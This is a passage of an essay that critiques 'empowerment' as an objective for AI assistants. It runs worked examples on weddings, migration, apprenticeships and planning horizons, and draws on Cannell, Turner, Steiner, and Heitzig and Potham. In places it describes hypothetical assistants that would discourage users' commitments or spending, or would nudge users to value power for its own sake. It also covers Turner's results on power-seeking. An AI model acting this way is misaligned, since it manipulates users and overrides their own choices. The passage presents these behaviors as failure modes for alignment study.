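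Rawls's defenders can answer at least part of this. In *A Theory of Justice*, the people behind the veil take no interest in one another's interests, but Rawls says this does not make them egoists who care only about things like wealth and prestige. His later essay *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* rejects the charge of an arbitrary bias toward individualism and gives a place to political virtues and the good of a well-ordered society, as well as to primary goods. The argument continues in *Reassessing the Self* (Barman and Panda, 2025), which defends Rawls's view of the self against Sandel.

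### Fair shares and a score to maximize

Much of Rawls's answer depends on his using primary goods to settle what people may claim from one another. Suppose two people each receive a fair share of three units, and one spends two of them on a wedding. Both have had their full share, so neither has a complaint, and the theory doesn't count the wedding as a loss. That person's empowerment score still falls as soon as they pay the bill. Rawls's point that nobody has to take more doesn't help here, because an assistant whose objective is to raise this score treats refusing more as a loss.

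A fair share can also be enough. *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009), a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, quotes Rawls's later statement that his principle for the worst-off "does not require continual economic growth". On that reading, Rawls's ultimate concern is that nobody be subordinate to anyone else, and a society could decide to stop getting richer. Heitzig and Potham's total gives people less weight as they gain power, but it always rises when somebody gains more.

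They also mention using the measure as a limit on a machine that has some other aim. The machine might, for instance, have to keep long-term human power from falling below its starting level, a rule that a wedding could break. A fixed minimum would be closer to Rawls, and if it were 2 bits, the couple in the shop could marry without falling below it.

Piper points out that Schwartz's and Nagel's objections assume that the people behind the veil of ignorance are real, continuing persons, who will later discover their own convictions and may regret what they agreed to. A defender of Rawls can also reply that these people are only a device for testing principles, but designers can't say this about the user of an assistant, who already has a past, a religion and perhaps a husband.

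Rawls later revised his account of primary goods in response to critics. As Piper describes his 1980 Dewey Lectures, the people behind the veil have an overriding interest in developing their sense of justice. This justifies primary goods more narrowly, as what people need to live together as citizens. That justification may support Heitzig and Potham's equal shares, since a machine that divides resources among many people needs some way to compare their claims, but it gives much less support to an assistant advising one person on whether to marry.

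The best philosophical argument for extending primary goods to private decisions comes from Allen Buchanan, whom Kis discusses at length. Buchanan observed that people can be wrong about what is good and may change their minds. A rational person should therefore want freedom of speech, which helps expose mistakes, and wealth, which is useful for whatever they come to value next. Proponents of empowerment use much the same argument when they say that human goals change.

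Kis replies with the case of an ascetic who believes that, in a world with so much misery, the only life worth living is to work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. If the ascetic has three units to spare, giving them all away leaves one bundle and zero bits. Holding back one unit leaves five bundles and 2.32 bits. Buchanan's argument favors holding something back in case the ascetic becomes a hedonist. Kis objects that this is not a neutral precaution, because an ascetic who saves for future pleasures has already stopped living by their belief.

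Kis may overstate the conflict, since people can hold a belief firmly and still insure against being wrong. But how much insurance is sensible depends on how likely the ascetic is to change their mind and how much the money would help the poor in the meantime, neither of which affects the gain of 2.32 bits.

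## How is a life tied to one place scored?

Where people live also affects their score. In an example with five towns along a road, A to E, a villager can stay put or move to the next town in either direction at each step. Within two steps, someone who starts in A can reach A, B or C, which gives 1.58 bits of empowerment. Someone who starts in C can reach all five towns and has 2.32 bits. An assistant that moved a villager from A to C would therefore add 0.74 bits. The gain doesn't depend on what the villager wants, so it would be the same for a young man who is tired of A and for a widow who has a farm, a sister and her husband's grave there.

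Earlier researchers had noticed that central positions tend to score highly, and Ji and colleagues have worked out why. Every way of behaving that is open to the widow implies a forecast of where she will be later. Imagine an onlooker who doesn't know which one she has picked and must rely on a single compromise forecast, chosen so that the worst surprise she could cause is as small as possible. Her potential empowerment is exactly the size of that surprise:

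$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \min_{q} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s)$ contains every forecast she could make true from her present state, $q$ is the compromise, and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average number of extra bits of surprise from relying on $q$ when $p$ is correct. In C, the best compromise gives each of the five towns a probability of one fifth, so the surprise is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, whichever town she goes to. In A, the forecast has to cover only three towns, so the surprise is $\log_2 3$. Geometrically, the best compromise is the center of $\mathcal{P}(s)$, and empowerment is the radius.

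On an open five-by-five grid that Ji and colleagues simulated, the middle square scored highest. But the best position isn't always in the middle of the map. In another simulation, an agent started at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top gave access to further areas. An agent that sought high potential empowerment fetched the key first, then went to the middle of the space it could now use. A driver's license or a work permit might similarly give a villager access to more places.

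Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as time saved. Suppose someone makes repeated trips from C and has one plan for reaching each town. They need five trips on average to reach a given town if they pick a plan at random each time, but only one if they use the right plan. The logarithm of this ratio is again $\log_2 5$. A position therefore scores highly if different plans lead quickly from it to different regions, as they do from a doorway between two rooms. When Ji and colleagues added narrow openings to their grids and set the discount factor at 0.95, a planning horizon of about twenty steps, the highest scores followed the openings.

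A town on a mountain pass has the same advantage. Suppose there are three villages on each side of the pass, and in one step a villager can stay put, move to either of the other villages on the same side, or move to the pass. A villager then has four places within reach, or 2 bits. Someone who lives at the pass can stay there or move to any of the six villages, which makes seven places, or 2.81 bits. An agent that keeps maximizing potential empowerment will go to such a place and remain there, because its score would fall if it left. The metric therefore does not penalize staying in one place forever if that place is a junction.

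Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power is also higher for villagers near the middle of the road, though by a smaller margin. If each town is one goal, the discount factor is 0.9 and the exponent is 2, the value they prefer, a villager in A scores 1.78 bits and one in C scores 1.98.

An assistant could also raise the widow's score without moving her. A bus that covered two towns in one step would bring all five within her reach and give her 2.32 bits at home. But an assistant guided only by the score would have no reason to prefer the bus, and would favor moving her if that were easier. Ji and colleagues prove that when some outcomes matter more than others, a position can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still be almost useless for getting what matters. The extra towns within reach of C may be worth nothing to the widow, and at C she is two steps from home.

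### Leaving, staying and having to go

Two people who never leave their village may differ in whether they want to leave and whether they can. In a study of Cape Verde, *Migration in the age of involuntary immobility*, Carling (2002) proposed that researchers separate the wish to migrate from the ability to do so. According to the Migration Policy Institute, more than half of respondents to government surveys there typically say they wish to emigrate, and many of them can't. The sociologist Kerilyn Schewel built on this distinction in *Understanding Immobility* (2020), which argues that migration research has concentrated on what makes people move and neglected what makes them stay. Schewel calls immobility involuntary when people want to leave but can't, voluntary when they could leave but prefer to stay, and acquiescent when they neither want to leave nor are able to.

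Potential empowerment depends only on what people are able to do. If nobody can leave A, everyone there scores zero. Salge and colleagues would think this sensible, since they take the near-universal preference for freedom over imprisonment as a sign that people value keeping their options open. If the widow can leave but stays, she has 1.58 bits, the same as a neighbor who is packing to go, so voluntary immobility doesn't lower her score. Her effective empowerment, however, is zero if she is certain to stay.

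This difference between the two measures affects many people. In *Who aspires to stay?*, Schewel and Fransen analyzed survey data on people aged 16 to 23, an age when people are especially likely to migrate. The share who wanted to stay in their home country ranged from 61 percent in Ethiopia to 82 percent in Vietnam. Between 32 and 57 percent wanted to stay in the place where they lived.

Neither measure handles the opposite problem well, that people may be unable to stay. In *The Capability to Stay*, Schewel (2026) defines this capability as the real freedom to achieve well-being where one lives. It is not just the reverse of being able to leave, and people who stay don't necessarily have it, because they may be staying in misery. Schewel distinguishes four situations, according to whether people have the capability to stay, to leave, both or neither. The table applies these to villagers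 in A and adds a fifth, in which a flood has made the town uninhabitable.

| Situation in A | Schewel's term | Towns within reach | Potential empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can live well there, can leave | Mobility freedom | A, B, C | 1.58 |
| Can live only badly there, can leave | Displacement exposure | A, B, C | 1.58 |
| Cannot live there at all, can leave | (flooded town) | B, C | 1 |
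| Can live well there, cannot leave | Constrained well-being | A | 0 |
| Can live only badly there, cannot leave | Compounded vulnerability | A | 0 |

If the only employer in A closes, a villager may drop from the first row to the second with no change in score. A more detailed description of the world, one that distinguished living well in A from living badly there, would register the loss. A villager in the first row could live well in A or, perhaps by neglecting the farm, live badly there, and so would have four outcomes, or 2 bits. Losing the chance to live well would lower the score by 0.42 bits, oddly the same amount as losing the chance to live badly.

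The flood lowers the widow's score by 0.58 bits. Her score would fall by the same amount if the flood destroyed B, where she has never wanted to live, provided the road stayed open. Someone with a hundred towns within reach would lose less than 0.02 bits if a flood destroyed the one town where they had always lived. Rising rents may lower the score more than a flood would, because they also use up money that could have paid for other things.

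Displacement can even raise a person's score. If the authorities resettle the widow in C, she can reach B, C, D and E, which gives her 2 bits, more than she had before the flood. Her effective empowerment may rise as well. It was zero while she was certain to stay in A, but it is 1 bit if she is now equally likely to choose B or C.

Schewel takes an example of lost and gained options from David Bacon's book on Veracruz, in Mexico. After the North American Free Trade Agreement, foreign-owned factory farms undercut local producers. The price paid to Mexican pork producers fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2010, and 4,000 pig farms closed. Many of the people who left were recruited to work in a North Carolina slaughterhouse by Smithfield Foods, whose subsidiary ran a huge hog-raising operation in Veracruz. A farmer who lost the farm and gained the chance of a job in North Carolina has exchanged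 one possible outcome for another, so the number of outcomes stays the same. Some of the affected communities campaigned for "the right to stay home".

Many other people have to leave much more suddenly. According to the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026*, conflict and violence caused 32.3 million movements within countries in 2025, the highest figure on record. Some people moved more than once. Disasters caused another 29.9 million movements, according to ThePrint's (2026) coverage of the report, and 82.2 million people were living in displacement at the end of the year.

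### The price of staying

Economists have tried to measure how much people value staying where they are by asking what it would take to make them move. For *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) added questions to a nationally representative survey of American household heads in 2018 and 2019. Each question offered a choice between staying in the current location and moving to one of two others. The three options differed in household income and two other features, such as the crime rate or the distance to family. Respondents were asked to assume that the options were otherwise identical and to give the percentage chance that they would choose each one. Most answered 16 such questions.

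The answers reveal how people trade income against moving. Let $\beta_y$ be the weight a person gives to the logarithm of income and $\delta$ the (usually negative) weight they give to having to move at all. For the person to be indifferent between moving and staying, their income in the new place must be

$$e^{-\delta/\beta_y}$$

times their present income. Koşar and colleagues found that for the average respondent, this factor was about 2. In other words, moving had a non-monetary cost of roughly 100 percent of household income, or $54,000, on top of any bill for the truck. People who described themselves as "rooted" in their community would need an extra 230 percent of their income, and those who called themselves "mobile" an extra 34 percent.

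Individuals varied widely around these averages. The median cost was $31,000, but nearly a quarter of people had a cost above $100,000, and a fifth had a cost of zero or less, meaning they would move for nothing or even pay to move. The estimates leave out the 12 percent of respondents who gave staying a probability of 100 percent in every scenario. These respondents spent less time on the survey, so some may have been rushing, but for others perhaps no salary would have been enough.

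Family accounts for a large part of the value of a place. The median respondent would give up 43 percent of their income to live near family, with a figure of 56 percent among the rooted and 29 percent among the mobile. But respondents would also give up 62 percent of income on average to avoid a move of just 0.2 miles, which would leave friends and neighbors within a ten-minute walk. Koşar and colleagues offered some respondents an exact copy of their present home in the new location. This made no significant difference to reluctance to move in the sample as a whole, though it mattered to the rooted. If attachment means that a similar substitute won't do, offering a copy of the house is a good test for it, and the copy doesn't come close to removing people's reluctance to move.

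These answers did predict behavior, even though hypothetical questions are easy to answer carelessly. Respondents who later moved had costs lower by about 21 percent of income than those who didn't. Olav Sorenson and a Danish colleague found similar evidence in where Denmark's blue-collar workers moved in 2002. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The ties that bind*, a job 40 miles from home had to pay about $9,500 a year more than one 20 miles away to attract a worker.

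Other estimates are far higher. In a 2011 study, John Kennan and James Walker put the average cost of moving at $312,000. Ransom (2026), in *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move*, thinks that earlier estimates like this one also count other things that keep people in place, which the survey measures separately. The estimates also depend heavily on the model's time horizon and how finely it divides the map, so the dollar figures are not directly comparable.

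Ransom compares three explanations of why people stay. Moving may be expensive or distressing. People may not know about opportunities elsewhere, or may not get job offers from there. Or they may have lasting preferences for particular places, often because of work or family. If an assistant helped with a fare or a missing job offer, potential empowerment would rise. A lasting preference for A doesn't affect potential empowerment, because the person can still reach the same towns. Someone who would need to be paid $155,000 to leave, the average for rooted people, has the same score as someone who would leave without being paid, provided that both could leave.

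The evidence favors lasting preferences, though they are probably not the only cause. Howard and Shao (2026), in *The Dynamics of Internal Migration*, found that the share of Americans living in a different state than they did $t$ years earlier grows with the square root of $t$. About 3 percent of Americans moved to another state in 2024. Starting from that figure, the square-root rule gives 6 percent after four years and 9 percent after nine. Ransom says the moving-cost model predicts steady growth, which would give 12 and 27 percent. Growth may be slower partly because many people who leave later return.

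The explanations also predict different behavior after a disaster. If high moving costs keep people in place, those forced to leave should mostly stay where they end up, because going back would mean facing those costs again. If people have a lasting preference for home, many should return. Howard and Shao's model of lasting preferences fits migration from Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 better than the moving-cost model. But Ransom points out that researchers can't determine from the data alone how long preferences last, so the result depends partly on assumptions that nobody can test.

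Ransom reports that 47 percent of people in the American survey were rooted, 42 percent were mobile and only 11 percent were "stuck", meaning that they wanted to move but couldn't. An assistant could raise stuck people's scores by removing obstacles they resent. A new option elsewhere would raise rooted people's scores just as much, but most of them say they don't want to move and might well not use it.

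### When moving helps

People can be wrong about what they would gain by leaving, and the best evidence comes from a volcanic eruption in Iceland. It began on January 23, 1973, on the edge of a prosperous fishing town of 5,200 people in the Westman Islands, and everyone left within hours. Lava and ash destroyed about 30 percent of the homes, and the government paid their owners the replacement value. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2016) used the path of the lava as a natural experiment, because it gave some families, more or less at random, a reason not to return. By the end of 1975, 42 percent of the people from destroyed houses had not come back, compared with 27 percent of those whose houses survived.

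Among people under 25 who moved because of the loss of a house, moving raised earnings by about $27,000 a year, nearly as much as the comparison group earned on average, and added almost four years of education. They were also less likely to die before 50 and more likely to marry. People over 25, mostly the parents, earned slightly less than they would have otherwise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

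The islands were among the richest places in Iceland, so these young people were not escaping poverty. Nakamura and colleagues think that they were badly matched to their birthplace. The local economy depended on fishing, which suited many residents but not a future lawyer or computer specialist. An option count would have favored the move for a similar reason, since a town with one main industry offers fewer kinds of career. But it would also have favored moving a contented 50-year-old fisherman who had little time to train for any of those careers. The estimates apply only to people who moved because they had lost their homes. They give little information about those who would have returned anyway, and 58 percent of the people from destroyed houses did return.

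Nakamura and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere. Finnish farmers displaced by the Second World War earned more in the long run. Chicago children whose families had to leave public housing before it was demolished grew up to earn more than children from nearby buildings that remained. People displaced by Hurricane Katrina also had higher incomes years later. These studies mainly measure income, employment and education, so a widow who never got used to her new town might count as a success.

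Attachment can also develop because people have no alternative. Schewel notes that some people who say they want to stay in very poor conditions have never seriously considered moving, while others refuse to leave a war zone because the place is part of who they are. The two groups' behavior may look the same. Even taking an active part in village life is weak evidence that someone is content. Carling, Czaika and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of involuntary immobility on development*, found that people who wanted to migrate but had little chance of doing so were generally more active in their communities and searched harder for jobs. The researchers had expected them to show less initiative at home.

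Under potential empowerment, the assistant would make leaving possible, which doesn't require guessing anyone's wishes. But seeing who then leaves may not show who would gain from moving. In Iceland, the islanders whose houses survived were also free to leave, and most of them came back. The young people who gained so much had moved because the lava had destroyed the homes they would otherwise have returned to.

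## Does a longer planning horizon remove the penalty on commitment?

The eight-town comparison covered a single year. A metric that looks further ahead might penalize marriage less, by an amount that depends partly on the planning horizon the modeler chooses.

One way to set the planning horizon is to fix a number of steps, $n$, and count the states a person could be in after exactly that many. The count leaves out everything that happens before or after step $n$. The other way is to use a discount factor, which reduces an outcome's weight for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per year, an outcome ten years away has 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and one thirty years away has 4 percent.

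Salge and colleagues say that a fixed horizon gives empowerment a "cone of view", and nothing beyond it affects the score. An agent that looks one step ahead scores the same in a tiny locked room as in an open field, provided that it can take one step in every direction. This limit matters less where the world is much the same everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues found that, in a maze, squares with high empowerment over a few steps also tended to be close to all the other squares. Lives are less regular than mazes, and the tenth year of a career may offer choices that are not apparent in the first.

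Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the choice of horizon $n$ is arbitrary and that the score may never converge as $n$ grows. Turner's example is an abstract diagram, but it would fit a sailor who can be in any of four ports in even-numbered years and is always aboard ship in odd-numbered ones. His empowerment is 2 bits at every even horizon and zero at every odd one. Turner also shows that two positions can score the same at every horizon even though one gives more control over the path. A woman who can choose separately where to spend her thirties and her sixties may score no higher than one whose choice for her thirties also determines where she spends her sixties.

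### Three years in the eight towns

Suppose a couple in K has the same choices as a couple in H, except that H is the town they can move to. A person can be single or married in each of eight towns, so there are 16 possible states. The table shows how many of these states each person in H can reach.

| Horizon | Single | Married, can separate | Married, cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 states, 3.17 bits | 3 states, 1.58 bits | 2 states, 1 bit |
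| 2 years | 16 states, 4 bits | 10 states, 3.32 bits | 2 states, 1 bit |
| 3 years or more | 16 states, 4 bits | 16 states, 4 bits | 2 states, 1 bit |

The single person can reach every state in two years, by moving in the first and marrying in the second. If separation is possible, the married person can do so in three, by separating, moving and marrying again. The gap therefore falls from 1.58 bits over one year to 0.68 over two and zero over three.

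But only two of the married person's 16 states, married in H and married in K, are compatible with staying in the marriage. The other 14 require ending it. Six of these are new marriages in other towns, which count as much as the present one because the state description doesn't name the spouse. If the couple can't separate, the gap grows with the horizon, from 2.17 bits after one year to 3 bits after two. A longer horizon thus removes the penalty on marriage only if the couple can separate, and otherwise increases it.

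The tie at three years creates another problem, because everyone in the eight towns now scores 4 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all positions look alike to an agent that can reach everything. In a maze of 100 squares, every square scores $\log_2 100$, about 6.64 bits, once the horizon is long enough to cross the maze. An assistant guided by the three-year score would have no reason to discourage a wedding or to help a trapped wife leave a year sooner.

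A discount factor avoids this flattening, but then the gap never quite closes. Take Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power with their preferred exponent of 2, and treat each of the 16 states as a goal. The single person needs at most two years to reach any of them and the married person at most three, so their scores are

$$\log_2(1+8\gamma^2+7\gamma^4) \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2(1+2\gamma^2+7\gamma^4+6\gamma^6).$$

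The gap shrinks from 0.76 bits with a discount factor of 0.5 to 0.21 bits with 0.9 and 0.02 bits with 0.99. If the couple can't separate, it grows from 1.46 bits to 2.97 bits over the same range.

For effective empowerment, a longer horizon can even reverse a ranking. Over one year, the undecided spouse who was equally likely to stay or separate scored 1 bit, and the loyal one with a 1 percent chance of separating scored 0.08. Over ten years, if anyone who separates stays single in H, the undecided spouse will almost certainly have separated, so that score falls to about 0.01 bits. The loyal spouse now scores higher, at 0.45 bits, but only because there is a 10 percent chance that they will have separated.

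### Training that pays off later

Long training also narrows a person's choices, but a longer horizon affects it differently. For example, an apprentice might be in the first year of a six-year contract that she can't break. Once qualified, she can choose among 16 jobs each year. Her untrained friend can choose among four each year.

The friend has 2 bits at every horizon. The apprentice has zero at any horizon up to five years, because she will still be an apprentice, and 4 bits from six years onward. The metric would therefore score the apprentice below the friend at a five-year horizon and above the friend at six.

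A longer horizon raises the apprentice's score because of what she can do if she keeps her commitment, while it raises the married person's score because of what they could do after ending the marriage. It therefore gives an assistant a good reason to support the apprenticeship, but it only removes a reason to oppose the marriage.

### Do most long-term goals call for the same means?

Jacob Cannell's case for maximizing people's empowerment, published in 2022, depends on a long horizon. It starts from the observation that plans for very different long-term goals begin alike. Someone who hopes to found a monastery in thirty years and someone who hopes to sail around the world would both do well to stay healthy, learn useful things and save money. Suppose a utility function $u$ describes how much a person values each state. An assistant that knew $u$ would look for the plan with the highest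 expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, u(s_t).$$

Cannell claims that as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best plan for a wide class of utility functions converges on the plan that maximizes empowerment. The assistant could then do without $u$. This would be a great advantage, because errors in modeling a person's values grow as one looks further ahead.

Cannell finds support for this in evolution. People typically have children at about age thirty, roughly 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms after birth. That is much too far ahead for a brain to plan toward explicitly. In Cannell's view, evolution instead produced drives for things that are useful almost whatever happens, such as knowledge, status and wealth.

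The argument has several conditions. The horizon must be long and the world complex. The utility function must be fairly ordinary, and Cannell accepts that the convergence fails for someone who wants to die. The assistant's estimate of empowerment must reflect what the person could realistically do. Turner notes that some sequence of choices would lead any reader to a winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. The assistant must also keep track of who the person is, or it might add options by turning them into somebody else.

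Some experimental evidence suggests that a longer horizon helps. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a simulated assistant to keep many states within another agent's reach, without telling it what that agent wanted. In one test, the other agent could collect a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the way because the agent would have had fewer options inside, but with a longer horizon it moved aside. However, an agent can presumably walk back out of a tunnel, so the test is more like a marriage that people can leave than a binding vow.

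Turner gives the argument some mathematical support. In a range of environments, most reward functions (rules that assign a value to each state) have an optimal plan that keeps the agent's options open. But Turner also proves that this doesn't always hold, even for a perfectly patient agent. Turner measures power roughly by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. In one small example, an agent can move to a position with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the less powerful position is better for two-thirds of reward functions, because going to the other would be a detour.

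Even where the argument works, it applies mainly to the early part of a life. Cannell says that plans for different ends look alike at first and diverge later. People often marry, have children or take vows around when their plans diverge. Convergence is a good reason for an assistant to help a teenager stay healthy and finish school, but the assistant can't use it to decide when preparation should stop.

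### Saving without ever spending

Charlie Steiner raised this problem in a reply to Cannell. Steiner argued that an AI that only wants its user to be powerful would oppose the user doing anything with that power, because doing things may use it up. It would prefer to persuade the user to want power for its own sake. Steiner compares a person's changing values to water running downhill and power to the ocean. So many rivers lead there that the person ends up in the same place whatever they wanted at the start.

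The shop from the earlier example shows how the pressure to save can build. Suppose that savings double every ten years and the shop keeps selling the same four goods. Someone with three units has 5.13 bits of empowerment now, and will have 7.71 bits in ten years and 10.83 in twenty if they spend nothing. If they spend two units on a wedding, they have 2.32 bits now, 3.91 in ten years and 6.13 in twenty. The loss from the wedding therefore rises from 2.81 bits to 3.81 and then to 4.70 as the horizon lengthens. The horizon also moves forward as the person ages, so an assistant that looks ten years ahead will tell a thirty-year-old user to save for age forty, then repeat the advice ten years later for age fifty.

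Another of Cannell's critics objected that no cutoff is right, because one that is too short makes the assistant neglect anything whose benefits take longer to arrive, while one that is too long makes it discourage its user from ever spending anything. Any fixed number of years also produces strange results at the boundary, as when one extra year raised the apprentice's score from zero to 4 bits.

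Cannell agrees that a long horizon favors saving and investing over spending, but rejects Steiner's prediction about the user's goals. Cannell argues that an AI aiming to empower someone would have no incentive to change that person's ultimate goals, and would even have reason to give them power over itself. Steiner replies that the AI could leave the goals alone and still prevent them from affecting the world.

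One of Cannell's two proposed remedies for hoarding is to tune the AI's discount factor to match the user's, so that it would give up some distant wealth for more in the near future. Cannell warns that too much of this would undermine the convergence argument, which depends on patience. Matching the discount factor also doesn't solve the problem, because a metric that discounts the future more heavily gives more weight to what a person could buy soon but still lowers the score when they buy it. Even with a one-year horizon, the wedding lowered the score by 2.81 bits. In the eight towns, heavier discounting also increased the penalty on a marriage that the couple could end.

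The other remedy is to have the AI learn what its user values in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. Cannell thinks short-term values are much easier to learn, and gives the example of an expensive meal eaten at home alone, which brings pleasure now but reduces later options. This would probably work for meals, but much of the value of a marriage or a vocation lies in the long term, which Cannell's scheme leaves to empowerment. An AI using learned short-term values could give a marriage credit for each pleasant evening, but it would give much less credit during a bad year, when a couple may stay together because of a promise or a shared past.

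### One discount factor for the person and another for the machine

Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors. The human's factor, $\gamma_h$, determines how far away a goal can be and still add much to a person's power. The robot's factor, $\gamma_r$, determines how much the machine cares about the person's power in later years compared with their power now. With one person, no uncertainty and the other parameters set to 1, the machine tries to minimize

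$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{\,k}\; 2^{-I_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the person's power $k$ years from now. Years in which the person has little power add the most to this sum.

The apprentice example shows how the two discount factors differ. Each person's present position and each job they could reach count as goals. In her first year, the apprentice is six years from any of the 16 jobs, so her power is $\log_2(1+16\gamma_h^{12})$, while her friend's is $\log_2(1+3\gamma_h^2)$. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, these are 2.46 and 1.78 bits. The apprentice has more power from the start and throughout, so the machine would favor the apprenticeship whatever its own discount factor.

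With $\gamma_h = 0.5$, the distant jobs hardly count, and the apprentice starts with almost no power, while her friend has 0.81 bits. She doesn't overtake her friend until the fifth year. The machine would then favor the apprenticeship only if $\gamma_r$ were above about 0.86.

The robot's discount factor has no such effect on the penalty for marriage, because the gap between a person who stays single in H and one who stays married there is the same every year. With $\gamma_h = 0.9$, that gap is 0.21 bits, both in each year and in the robot's long-term scores.

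Heitzig and Potham's approach partly addresses hoarding. Their measure of what a person can attain accounts for the machine's own behavior, so a machine that always stopped people from using their options would lower the score it was trying to raise. They expect the machine to delay carrying out an irreversible order, because the person keeps the choice in the meantime, but to obey eventually.

In one of their worked examples, a person makes a mistake one time in ten when giving or confirming an order, and the machine cares only about the person's present power. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the machine asks for confirmation once. For factors close to 1 and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the number of times the person must state the order, including the first, is about

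$$\frac{\ln(1-\gamma_h)}{\ln \varepsilon}.$$

With $\gamma_h = 0.999$, the machine would ask twice. If a vow worked like the orders in this example, a longer planning horizon would make the machine check more often before helping someone take the vow, but would not make it refuse.

### When few years are left

Cannell acknowledges that mortality limits the planning horizon of an empowerment metric for human beings, since empowerment falls to zero at death, but expects advanced AI to remove this limit eventually by moving human minds onto computers. For people who will die, though, the penalties that a long horizon removes return in their last years.

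If a single person and a married one in H each have one year left to live, only the one-year figures apply, and the gap between their scores is again 1.58 bits. The married person no longer has time to separate, move and marry again, so they lose credit for lives they may never have wanted. Keeping the three-year horizon doesn't help, because if death is one of the states, both people will be in it after three years whatever they do, and both score zero.

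Under discounting, the risk of death has the same effect as extra impatience. If $\gamma_h$ is 0.9 and someone has a 30 percent chance of dying each year, each year of delay multiplies the value of a goal by $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, and the gap between single and married rises from 0.21 bits to 0.69. Long training also loses its advantage. The first-year apprentice scored higher than her friend only when this yearly factor was above about 0.85, so an old man with this risk of death who took up a craft on the same terms would lower his score, even if he wanted to learn it for its own sake.

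Heitzig and Potham describe a variant that might seem to help. It combines each person's power across their own lifetime before combining across people, and it gives the robot a separate discount factor for each person, which could reflect life expectancy. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to about twenty years and 0.5 to about two. With the other parameters again set to 1, help that matters only this year counts equally for two people with the same power, but a permanent gain of one bit counts ten times as much for someone with twenty years left as for someone with two.

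A longer planning horizon seems reasonable for an education or a new hip. But changing the weight on future years doesn't close a gap that is the same in every year, so a dying man would still score lower because he has a wife.

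## Who decides what counts as an option?

So far, the eight-town model has recorded whether a person is married but not to whom. Suppose the married person in H is a woman whose husband is Ben, and the designer now records whether a marriage is to him. Only she can be in that state, and if she separates she cannot return to it. The model now has 18 states: single in each of the eight towns, married to someone else in each of them, and married to Ben in H or K. After three years she could be in any of the 18, while the single person can still reach only 16. Ben's wife now has the higher score, by 0.17 bits.

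Suppose the designer also records everyone else's name. Each town has ten other possible partners, and marriage to each of them is a separate state. After two years the single person could be single in any town (8 states), married to one of the ten people in any town (80), or married to one of the ten from H and living with that person in K (10), for a total of 98. Ben's wife could be with Ben in H or K (2), single in any town (8), or newly married to one of the ten people in H (10), for a total of 20. The single person scores 2.29 bits higher.

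The table shows how many states each can reach, with the single person first. It assumes that couples in the other six towns can separate but not move.

| What the description records | After two years | After three years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |
| Town, and whether married | 16 and 10 | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
| Town, whether married, and whether to Ben | 16 and 11 | 16 and 18 | 16 and 18 |
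| Town, and the name of any spouse | 98 and 20 | 108 and 100 | 108 and 110 |

The facts of both lives are the same in every row, including who Ben is and the ten people living in each town. Yet the result at three years changes from a tie to a lead for the wife, and then to a lead for the single person.

A designer can often produce whichever ranking they like in this way. If each of two people can reach an outcome that the other can't, dividing one person's outcome finely enough will put that person ahead, as long as they control which of the finer outcomes occurs. Marcus and Davis raised a similar objection, that one can redefine the options from case to case. In decision theory, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) mention the problem in *Ranking Sets of Objects* as a reason for ignoring how many states of the world lead to a given outcome, since the number may depend only on how somebody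 happened to divide the states.

### What to record, and how finely

Salge and colleagues call empowerment universal because the same formula applies to any agent in any world. They also acknowledge that people who use it must make several choices that can affect the result. One is which features to include. In the original version, the agent's own senses determine this, but an assistant would more likely use whatever data it has. In bank and location records, a husband may look much like a flatmate who pays half the rent.

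Measuring empowerment by an agent's control over what it senses can overstate the agent's influence. Cannell notes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a simple mirror would give an agent a great deal of control over what it sees, and therefore prefers to measure influence on the future state of the world, as predicted by the agent's own model. This avoids most of the mirror problem, but somebody or something still has to decide what the model distinguishes.

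Extra detail does not always raise empowerment. If the description includes the weather, which nobody controls, a person's actions carry no more information than before. But such detail can lower goal-attainment power. Suppose the description of every marriage includes whether the spouse is in good or poor health, which chance decides each year with even odds. Each married state becomes two. If every state is a goal, those two together count as $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ goals under Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, whereas the original state counted as one. Over one year, ignoring delay, the married person's score drops from 1.58 bits to 1, and the single person's only from 3.17 to 3.09. Marriage now scores lower than before simply because the designer has recorded more about it.

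Philosophers trying to measure freedom ran into the same difficulty with actions. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) reviews their attempts. A driver who signals a turn by hand has moved an arm, put it out of the window and signaled. On Alvin Goldman's theory these are three acts, and since any movement can be described in endless ways, the count might never end. Donald Davidson saw one act with three descriptions. Ian Carter, who believes that freedom is a measurable physical quantity, follows Davidson. He divides space and time into a grid of small cells and counts the paths a person's body could take through it. An act gets more weight if its foreseeable effects fill a larger region, so a clap that starts an avalanche counts for more than one that doesn't.

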